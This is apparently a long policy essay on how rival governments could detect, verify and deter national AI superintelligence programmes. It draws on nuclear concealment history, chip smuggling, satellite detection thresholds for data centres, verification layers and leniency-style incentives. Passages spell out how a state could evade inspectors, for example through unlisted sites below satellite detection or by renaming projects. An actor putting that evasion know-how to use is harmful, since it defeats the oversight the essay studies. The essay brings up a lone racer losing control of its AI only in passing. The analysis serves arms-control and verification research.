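Some states admitted to their weapons programmes and benefited, at least for a time. South Africa, which had joined the NPT in 1991, announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them. Inspectors checked its account and found no sign that it was incomplete. Nobody punished South Africa for building the bombs or hiding them. But other countries were already lifting their sanctions because apartheid was ending, so it is hard to tell how much South Africa gained from its candour and how much from its change of government.

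Libya's reward was easier to see. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Two months earlier, officials had intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libyan uranium centrifuges, so Washington already knew part of what he was admitting. The United States ended its trade embargo in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

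Both governments were giving up their weapons, and the world rewarded them for disarming and letting inspectors confirm it. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how it would treat a government that announced a weapons programme and meant to continue it. An open bid for superintelligence would be that kind of announcement.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels to overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry concluded during the bombing that the West had talked Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. In 2018 John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korea's disarmament, and a North Korean vice foreign minister angrily rejected the comparison. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, so Gaddafi's fate can't explain why it built one, but his fate does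 give North Korea, or any state in its position, a good argument for keeping the bomb.

Keeping his weapons programme might not have saved Gaddafi, since he had no working bomb to give up. But other governments could become more wary of such deals without knowing whether it would have. Libya's reward for candour lasted about seven years, and any such promise depends on the next government's willingness to keep it.

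### Chips under export controls

The closest AI equivalent is the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022 and has changed several times since. The ban penalises having or selling certain chips, so a Chinese company with smuggled ones has good reason not to mention them.

DeepSeek shows how hard it is to interpret a company's statements about its chips once export controls apply. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first American rules and could sell to China until late 2023. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A month later Alexandr Wang claimed on television, without offering proof, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. SemiAnalysis,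 a chip research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but its total included several models of the same generation, and Nvidia had sold many of those chips to China legally.

Wang's and SemiAnalysis's estimates are about 24 times DeepSeek's figure, but they don't necessarily conflict with it, because DeepSeek described the chips behind one training run and the estimates covered everything the company could use. An honest company with only legal chips could have written the same report as a company hiding thousands of banned ones. DeepSeek's silence about the rest of its chips also proves little, because most AI companies, including American ones that face no such penalty, don't publish a full inventory.

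Estimates of smuggling are just as imprecise. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. American prosecutors could document much less in a case they announced in December 2025, which involved at least $160 million worth of chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export over about seven months.

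These figures can't simply be averaged because they measure different things. A court case covers what investigators could prove about one network, while Grunewald and Fist tried to estimate the whole trade from scattered reports. The true total is almost certainly higher than prosecutors have shown, but nobody can say by how much. An uncertainty of more than 100,000 chips matters a great deal to a government trying to judge China's AI programme.

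The controls can't be blamed for all of this uncertainty, since Chinese companies might not have published their chip holdings anyway. But they clearly gave people a reason to disguise purchases that would otherwise have appeared in Nvidia's sales records. Before the ban, Nvidia knew roughly how many of its best chips went to China. Smugglers now use shell companies and false paperwork to hide that number from the company.

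The controls have not stopped Chinese companies talking about their aims. DeepSeek's 2026 recruitment drive was open about both AGI and buying chips. Israel and Pakistan also kept quiet about whatever would bring a penalty and spoke more freely about the rest. If this holds for AI, companies would become careful about how they describe automated research if the threat were against recursive self-improvement, and about how they state their aims if it were against those.

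### Secrets that nobody found

All these cases are a biased sample, because historians can only study secrets that came out. South Africa's government revealed its own success. If it had destroyed its records and said nothing, Narang's list might show nine attempts at hiding and no successes. If three other states had also built a bomb in secret and never told anyone, the success rate would be 4 in 13, or 31%, instead of 10%. Three undiscovered arsenals are unlikely, since a state usually wants its enemies to know about its bomb eventually. It is much more plausible that some governments started secret programmes and quietly dropped them, which would mean that hiders get caught less often than the known cases suggest.

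The nuclear record probably understates how many AI secrets would last. A bomb that no one knows about can't deter anyone, but a state that uses a secret AI to find flaws in its rivals' software may gain more if nobody ever learns about it.

The bias can also make threats look worse than they are. A government that considers a weapons programme, hears a private warning and drops the idea leaves historians little evidence. Ten of the 29 states in Narang's count never tried to build a bomb, and fear of penalties may have influenced some of them, though it doesn't explain them all. Switzer reports that Sweden and Switzerland gave up mainly because they were divided at home over whether a bomb would make them safer, not because of foreign interference.

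Governments also threaten states they already distrust, and those states may have been secretive to begin with. Pakistan was concealing its purchases of enrichment equipment before Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, so the amendment can't have caused that secrecy, though it gave Zia a reason to keep lying about it. Iraq after 1981 comes closest to a case of a penalty causing concealment, because its secret programme followed an open reactor. But the penalty was Israel's bombing of that reactor, so Iraq's response is better evidence about hiding facilities than about hiding aims.

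## What can be seen of an AI programme that says nothing

If threats stopped governments and companies from stating their AI aims, their rivals would still have satellites, trade records, spies and whatever the programmes published or sold. These sources are good for finding large sites but much less useful for learning what a site is for, which a stated aim would have revealed.

### Data centres and electricity

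The largest AI data centres are easy to see. In March 2025 Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, expanded its plans for the site to eight buildings with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, estimates that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10 megawatts (MW) or more. That is enough power to run about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. The Abilene campus would be 120 times as large. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial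 buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

The 10 MW figure rests on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies probably do better. But smaller data centres look more like other buildings, because they use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

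Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw roughly the same power day and night, unlike most businesses. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 of them, the biggest using up to 500 MW. The local utility holds the records, so a foreign government would need the rival's cooperation or a spy to see them. Including smaller sites adds many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

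### Chips

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist even if no buyer says anything, because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

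Finding out who has the chips is harder. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, though smuggling makes that figure less certain. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would need about 1,000 MW and be as conspicuous as Abilene.

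The location of chips may be unknown even when their owner is known. Epoch has located the sites that house about 15% of the total, or three million chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites.

### People, papers and products

Building a leading model takes a lot of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), counts 287 contributors publicly listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. Any of them could change jobs, talk to a journalist or stop publishing.

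Rivals can notice when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, guessed that physicists there were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. He could guess this because physicists normally published. American AI companies had largely stopped doing so by 2024, so a company that stopped publishing now because it was starting something more dangerous wouldn't stand out.

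Staff may also become a poorer source of intelligence just as rivals need them more. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what a project is doing, though Baker and colleagues expect some to remain as managers, overseers and maintenance workers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable by flooding analysts with disinformation and noise.

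Published models are the most direct evidence of what a programme can do, because anyone can download an open model and test it. But they show only a minimum, since a developer may have something better that it hasn't released. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, said of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should assume this "at all times", according to The Washington Times (2025). That may be prudent, but someone who always assumes this will suspect China of hiding its best models whether it is candid or silent.

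Investigators can sometimes find out what a particular site does. The Washington Times (2025) reported in July that Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, had studied China's first underwater AI computing centre, off Hainan. They found that it was supporting assistants based on DeepSeek's models. China had never kept this centre secret, though, so the case is weak evidence of what investigators could learn about one it wanted to hide.

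### One building, several purposes

All these signs are better evidence of how much a programme could do than of what it is doing. Baker and colleagues say it is a large leap from locating a data centre to determining its use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly concludes that, without the other side's permission, states can detect large sites and unusual patterns in energy use, imports and payments, but have trouble identifying violations that consist only of software.

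The same chips can train a chatbot one month and run an intelligence recursion the next. A sensor on the power supply might tell training apart from serving customers, because the two use electricity differently, but Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse to show what is being trained or why. A company that sells a coding assistant while training its next model already uses its chips to write code, run experiments and train models, so a recursion might not show up on its electricity meter. DeepSeek's job adverts helped to fill this gap.

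### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be disastrous even for the winner and that states could agree to avoid one, partly because they could detect cheating. They think a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications" and separate from the rest of the economy.

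The two properties come from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. If outsiders can easily tell the military use from the civilian one, inspectors don't need to look very closely. If the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, inspectors are less likely to come across unrelated secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition. They think superintelligence is different because developing it would take the very largest data centres, filled with recognisable AI chips, but say this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

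Size separates a superintelligence project from most civilian AI. A hospital's program for reading X-rays doesn't need 100,000 chips. But size doesn't separate such a project from the work of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which train general models in the largest data centres they can get, sell access to them and use them to help write the code for their successors. These companies are also the most likely to build superintelligence, and their commercial models are part of the economy.

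Katzke and Futerman partly avoid this problem by proposing a treaty on all "frontier general purpose systems", whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then only have to check whether anyone was building a model above the permitted size, which is much easier. But the treaty would also restrict the next commercial models. States that want to allow those and ban only the pursuit of superintelligence will have to tell the two apart, and in a modern AI company the difference lies mostly in what the managers intend and how far they let the AIs run the research.

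### Surprises and small steps

A programme's size is also an unreliable guide to how advanced it is. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that it needed far less money and infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold concludes that governments should watch algorithms, model designs and training data as closely as chips and data centres.

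DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the 2,048 chips it reported using to train V3 would have drawn about 2 MW. That is a fifth of the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre, so satellite images would not have revealed the training run. However, DeepSeek had published a report on V3 the month before it released R1, and officials could have learned of its progress by reading it. Their surprise at R1 is therefore also evidence of how much rivals would lose if companies stopped publishing.

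Slow progress is hard to detect for a different reason. In the MIRI paper, Abecassis expects AI to speed up AI research smoothly, so outsiders may never be able to name a day when recursive self-improvement began. He compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state takes a disputed territory in pieces too small to justify a war. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, for instance by giving it better tools, so an inspector's assessment may soon be out of date.

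A company might speed up its research tenfold without crossing MAIM's red line of fully autonomous AI research. Suppose AIs do 90% of the research work almost instantly, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. Research then takes about a tenth of the time, which is the speedup Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. But the project still relies on people, so a rival might face the danger without the event that is supposed to trigger its response. The speedup would be smaller if people couldn't keep up with the AIs' output.

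### Why inspectors start with a list

Inspectors have solved a similar problem for nuclear material, which also has both civilian and military uses, by making states declare what they have. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must report all their nuclear material to the IAEA and describe the plants that handle it. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's records.

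The comparison can expose a lie even when inspectors can't find what the state is hiding. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations over a number of years, so inspectors knew the declaration was wrong, though they never found the missing plutonium. North Korea refused the agency's request to visit two undeclared sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

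New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, worked the same way. Each side gave the other detailed data on its missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year and could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

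For AI, a list of declared data centres would help because any unlisted one would break the rules whatever its owner was doing there, so inspectors would not have to prove what its chips were for. A list would also let a small number of visits cover a large number of sites. If a state declared 100 data centres and lied about what five of them were doing, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five, and the state couldn't know in advance which sites they would choose. Visits would help only if inspectors could tell that a site was not doing what the state had declared.

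Inspectors are much less able to detect activity at sites that a state hasn't declared, as Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed in the 1980s. After that failure, the IAEA gained wider powers to request information and visit undeclared sites, under an agreement that states can choose to sign. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services instead of discovering them itself.

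### The danger of being on the list

Under MAIM, a list of AI data centres would also be a list of targets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a version of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They find that monitoring is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arming is so expensive. To be sure that a state is complying, its rival has to see a lot, and what it sees may help it attack. Katzke and Futerman call this the transparency-security tradeoff. A state may prefer an arms race if it would have to reveal too much to be trusted.

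Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq after the Gulf War, where the government had good reason to fear inspectors. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications without telling the UN. More recently, Iran had declared to the IAEA the three sites that the United States bombed in 2025. The Americans had long known about them, so the declarations probably didn't cause the attack, but they didn't prevent it either.

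Katzke and Futerman think the tradeoff hardly applies to superintelligence, because rivals can already see the huge data centres it would need. Baker and colleagues also play down the risk. They consider a list of sites much less sensitive than details of what runs there, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

These arguments are good for the largest sites. Listing the Abilene campus would tell China nothing it couldn't read in the news. They are weaker for the smaller or less obvious sites that satellites miss, which are the ones inspectors most need listed. The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who destroyed every base on the Soviet list would still have faced the missiles on submarines at sea, whose positions neither side disclosed. A state whose AI programme depends on a few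 listed data centres has no equivalent reserve unless it keeps other sites off the list.

Despite this danger, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's sites. Listing a site protects it, at least on paper, and a site left off loses that protection. Inspectors don't check the lists, and each government decides what to include, so the exchange reveals little about what the two countries are hiding. But it shows that rivals will name their sites if naming them brings protection. A state that threatens to sabotage AI data centres gives its rival a reason to hide them instead.

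### How well could inspectors check an AI agreement?

In RAND's scheme, companies and governments would confidentially declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they used them for. Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

- Security features inside the chips would record what the chips had done.
- Devices on the network would check the data passing between chips.
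- Sensors such as power meters would show how hard the chips were working, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched.
- Whistleblower programmes would let staff report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff.
- National intelligence services would go on spying.

The layers matter because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the percentages here are invented. If inspectors would detect 90% of false reports about listed sites but only 30% of unlisted sites, the state will use an unlisted site and face a 30% chance of being caught. With six independent layers, each with a 30% chance of catching an unlisted site, the chance that at least one would succeed rises to 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews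 and human spies all at once. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 76%.

Much of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Current AI chips have some of the necessary security features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot to test an AI system without exposing its developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues still expect a determined state to get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. A precise system might need one device for every chip, which would mean building and installing millions. The network devices that could see everything would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment that surrounds the chips.

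*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), MIRI's survey of the options, agrees that many of the ideal tools aren't yet feasible, but suggests that more access can often replace them. For example, an inspector who can enter the data centre needs less special equipment. This works technically, but it worsens the tradeoff between transparency and security, because the inspector also sees more that the state would rather hide.

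Finding undeclared sites is the hardest part of monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. If new chips were tracked from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. The first list of existing chips would therefore matter more than any later one, and states would have to write it when they trusted each other least.

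How hard a secret programme is to find depends on what the agreement bans. Four of the proposals would ban training a model with more than a set number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the table assumes that training achieves 40% of that.

| Size of site | Power | Can outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
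|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Difficult, even if nobody hides it | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Very likely, and hard to hide | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

The middle column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who warn that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence. A state that wanted to break the permissive limit within a year would need a site near the top of that range. It could break the strict limit in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. An agreement would have to lower its limits as algorithms improve.

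*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a further difficulty with banning research itself. Testing new ideas takes relatively few chips, and the people and software involved leave hardly any physical trace. Inspectors can still monitor public research, but that only detects programmes that aren't hiding their work.

These limits matter for deterrence even without a treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while states can see into each other's AI projects. They think visibility is probably high now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but say this could change.

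How good the checks must be also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. In Katzke and Futerman's game, restraint by both states is worth 10 to each, and a race between them is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above 11%. Even poor checks could provide that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 9, p would have to be above 50%, and if it were worth 10 or more, no amount of checking would be enough. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low value because they expect a lone racer to lose control of its AI, provoke a war or destroy its own democracy. Leaders who expect to win a strategic monopoly would give it a much higher value.

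States could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews sooner than other checks, because these need no new hardware. Both depend on staff who know what a project is for and are willing to tell a foreign inspector. Threats over stated aims would make such people harder to find, since a company that feared sabotage would tell fewer staff what the project was for and warn them not to discuss it.

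## Rules that respond to stated aims without rewarding silence

A government that wants to deter a rival's bid for superintelligence and still hear about it early has to make sure the rival loses less by declaring its programme than by hiding it. In the earlier invented example, a state that declared its programme expected to lose 60, while one that hid it expected to lose only 40. Several rules could change those numbers, some by changing what triggers the threat and others by changing the penalty for hiding or the benefit of declaring.

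### Questions about words, threats over acts

Under the mildest rule, a government would respond to a stated aim by asking questions and watching more closely, and would make threats only in response to actions. If Tang Jie announced another plan for self-improving AI at Z.AI, Washington would ask Beijing how many chips the work would use and whether people would still direct it. Washington would also assign more analysts to the company, but it would not threaten anyone unless AIs there began designing their successors without people.

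A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, contains a similar step. Under Article I, the parties would commit to a process for resolving disputes between them so that they could avoid unnecessary "protective actions". Without a treaty, the American and Chinese governments could raise their questions through the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026.

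A state that doesn't intend to cross the red line then loses little by announcing its aim. The main danger is that the rival's spies will mistake its project for a forbidden one, as they did with four in ten harmless projects in an earlier example. If good answers and closer watching cut that to one in ten, the state expects to lose 10 by speaking and 40 by staying quiet. A state that does intend to cross the line still does better by staying quiet. If the extra watching raises its chance of being hit from 0.3 to 0.5, it expects to lose 50 by speaking and 40 by staying quiet. But that gap is half what it was under the original threat, and a company that needs investors might accept it.

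The weakness of this rule is that a rival's statements affect how a government interprets its activity. If two states ran identical data centres, a rival would more readily suspect the one whose leaders had promised superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja want to punish an activity, yet they cite company chiefs' remarks as evidence that the activity is coming. A government could promise to strike only on evidence that would be enough without the rival's statements, but nobody outside could check whether it kept that promise. Some states would therefore still be careful about what they say, though they would have less reason to be than under an open threat against announcements.

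### Leaving the trigger vague

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vagueness as one of three ways to shape a rival's view of the risk, along with precise red lines and continuing talks. They point out that laws can constrain people with loose terms such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, is unusually fragile. Delaney gives a military example. NATO countries have not said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that they never would.

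These examples concern acts. Vagueness about whether words count has a different effect, because a state can easily stop talking. Suppose a state leaves its data centres in view, gives the work a bland name and expects to lose 30, since a rival may see through the name. If it announces its real aim, it expects to lose 30 if words don't count and 60 if they do. A state that sees only a one-in-ten chance that words count therefore expects to lose 33 by speaking, so it keeps quiet. Giving up the programme is a much bigger sacrifice, and a one-in-ten chance that the programme crosses a red line may not be enough to make the state do it. A vague threat can therefore lead a state to hide its aims while continuing its programme.

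Hendrycks and Khoja would address uncertainty by having governments tell each other how they would respond to specific developments. The comparison with law is of limited help. "Reasonable" works in law because judges decide what it meant in each case and other people can read their decisions, but no judge would rule on whether China had been reasonable to sabotage a training run in Texas.

A government can have the benefits of vagueness without encouraging secrecy if it is vague about how much automation it will tolerate but clear that it won't threaten states for announcing their aims. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's position, since they reject "AGI" as a threshold.

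### Chips and training runs

A threat to act on the intelligence recursion leaves governments free to say what they like, but it takes effect very late. Abecassis argues in the MIRI paper that an accepted use, such as AIs that write software on their own, might be only a short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to notice that step and respond almost at once.

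The fullest proposal for an earlier trigger also comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by the number of calculations it uses. Developers could train freely below 10²² calculations, would need approval and monitoring up to 10²⁴, and could not go beyond that. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

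The coalition would look for chips through mandatory reporting, supply records, power use, intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites, rather than wait for owners to register them voluntarily. Scher and colleagues expect that Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding some.

Under these rules a state gains nothing by renaming a project and has to hide the chips themselves. If hiding the chips cost 40 in the example instead of 10, secrecy would cost 70 in total, more than the 60 for declaring.

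The agreement's ban on research that advances towards superintelligence makes purpose matter again. Scher and colleagues need this ban because better methods would weaken the limits on training. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2. After another such invention, a run just inside the 10²⁴ limit would match one of 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations today, which is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for R1. But a researcher can often present an idea covered by the ban as work on something permitted.

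Signatories would also have to watch what their companies announced. Article I, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it, bars them from developing superintelligence or permitting anyone in their jurisdiction to work towards it. A chief executive who told investors that superintelligence was his goal would be giving inspectors evidence against his own government. Such announcements would probably stop soon after the treaty took effect. Monitoring, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers would replace them as sources of information, and if the treaty later collapsed, the coalition would know less than it does now.

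The larger objection is how much the agreement would require people to give up. The limit is below the compute used to train R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so developers could not build new models on that scale, though people could still use existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and that the political will for it does not exist. Threats over small clusters would also be hard to believe. A coalition might fine a company for secretly keeping 20 chips, but it would be very unlikely to attack a nuclear power over them. The agreement's own enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions.

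### Punishing concealment more than declared work

A rival could also keep the same trigger and punish hidden work more heavily than declared work. In the example, doubling the penalty for a hidden programme from 100 to 200 raises the expected loss from hiding from 40 to 70, while the expected loss from declaring stays at 60. States would abandon programmes worth less than 60 and declare the rest.

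How much heavier the penalty has to be depends on how well the rival detects hidden work. If D is the penalty for declared work and H the penalty for hidden work, a state prefers to declare when

H > (pD − c) / q

In the example, H therefore has to exceed 167. If a state only renames a project, it loses nothing by hiding it, and the threshold rises to 200. If the rival also has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing through the new name, H has to exceed 600. A threat of that size would belong at the top of the escalation ladder, and few governments would believe that a rival would risk war over a project's name.

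Heavy penalties for concealment can also deter a state that is already hiding its work from admitting it, as they did with Iraq in the 1990s. A rival that wants such a state to come forward has to offer it a lighter penalty for doing so before the rival's spies find out.

Economists have studied this kind of bargain in fields such as environmental and safety regulation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches offenders only some of the time. They found that the authority saves money because it needn't search for people who report themselves, and that those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

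The same reasoning applies to the AI example. A state that hides a programme loses 40 on average. If the rival imposed a guaranteed loss of 39 on every state that declared a programme, perhaps through tariffs or a ban on chip sales, states would prefer to declare, and the threat would stop almost as many programmes as before. A reward for declaring also makes declaring more attractive than hiding.

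| What the rival does | Loss from declaring | Loss from hiding | Programmes that stop | What the others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the same penalty for both | 60 | 40 | Worth less than 40 | Hide |
| Doubles the penalty for hidden work | 60 | 70 | Worth less than 60 | Declare |
| Imposes a certain loss of 39 on declared work | 39 | 40 | Worth less than 39 | Declare |
| Gives a reward worth 25 for declaring | 35 | 40 | Worth less than 35 | Declare |

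Only the heavier penalty for concealment both produces candour and stops more programmes, but it is the least credible threat. The certain loss is easier to impose, but imposing it means treating superintelligence as a harm that money can make up for, like a chemical spill. A government that expects a rival's success to end its independence won't accept a tariff as compensation.

### How cartels responded to leniency

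The best evidence on whether such bargains work comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up markets. A leniency programme reduces or cancels the fine of a company that confesses, and the first to confess usually gets the best terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks 66 jurisdictions, and 61 of them now have such a programme.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested a model of cartel behaviour against 20 years of American prosecutions and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, explains that discoveries jumped after the United States introduced its programme and then fell back to their old level, which Miller took as a sign that companies were forming fewer cartels.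 Lapenta warns that this uses discovered cartels to draw conclusions about undiscovered ones. The record of secret bomb programmes has the same problem.

Companies seem much more willing to confess when leniency is guaranteed. In 2002 the European Commission promised that the first company to provide evidence of a cartel before an investigation opened would pay no fine. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that the Commission had received a confession before investigating in only 24% of the cartels it detected between 1996 and the reform. Afterwards the share nearly tripled.

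Most companies still applied only after an investigation had opened. This was true of 184 of the 338 applications in the Commission's decisions from 1996 to 2014, and Zhou cites an estimate of 80 to 90% for the United States. When the Commission opened an investigation into one cartel with a surprise raid, companies also became more likely to confess to other cartels that shared some of its members. By analogy, a state with several secret AI sites might declare the rest after a rival found one, though nobody has tested this on states.

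Companies are less likely to confess if they don't expect to be found out. Applications for leniency in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, but the number dropped by 20% the next year. One explanation Lapenta considers for the earlier fall is that authorities came to rely on confessions and moved staff away from looking for cartels themselves. Similarly, a government that cut back its spying once it began to receive good declarations about AI could expect the declarations to get worse.

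Cartel members confess partly because they fear that their partners will report them. In a laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and their colleagues, this fear strongly deterred cartels when a high fine was combined with immunity for the first to report, even if the authority had no chance of finding them by itself. A state running its own AI programme has no partner of that kind, though its staff, chip suppliers and allies may know enough to give it away.

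### Rewarding disclosure

Article 8 of the draft treaty in *An International treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states agree on ways to communicate dangers and protect whistleblowers. A government that expects an engineer to be able to report a secret project safely has to raise its estimate of q, the chance that a rival finds out. But the whistleblower's own government would have to provide the protection, and the governments with the most to hide would be the least likely to honour it.

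Other rewards go to the state. In the example, declaring leaves a state 20 worse off than hiding, so a reward worth more than 20 is enough to bring programmes into the open. Article 7 of the 2023 draft commits members to sharing the benefits of safe AI. Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under the draft treaty on the book's website, only members could own the chips that might lead to superintelligence.

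These offers would appeal to a country that can't easily make or buy advanced chips, but much less to the United States, which already has them. China might value access to American chips enough to declare its sites, but Washington would be giving up an advantage it has spent years protecting.

Rewards can also attract false admissions. If a state could earn chips by saying it had been pursuing superintelligence, some states that had never seriously tried would say so. A reward should therefore depend on a formal declaration that inspectors can check against the chips on site, rather than on a speech about national ambition.

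The reward a threatened state wants most is probably an assurance that its rival won't attack what it declares. Libya's similar bargain lasted only about seven years. Assurances from the state building the AI are no firmer. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could say or do before gaining a decisive lead that would bind it afterwards, because international pressure would no longer work. He suggests that American AI models could be built with a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and made to block any successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint.

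### Bargains without a court

The European Commission could make its promise of immunity automatic because companies could take it to court if it broke the promise. No court would hold a government to a promise to go easy on declared AI work. Declaring a programme makes it easier to target and gives that government no less reason to fear it. Rivals can foresee this, so the promise of leniency is even harder to believe than the threat.

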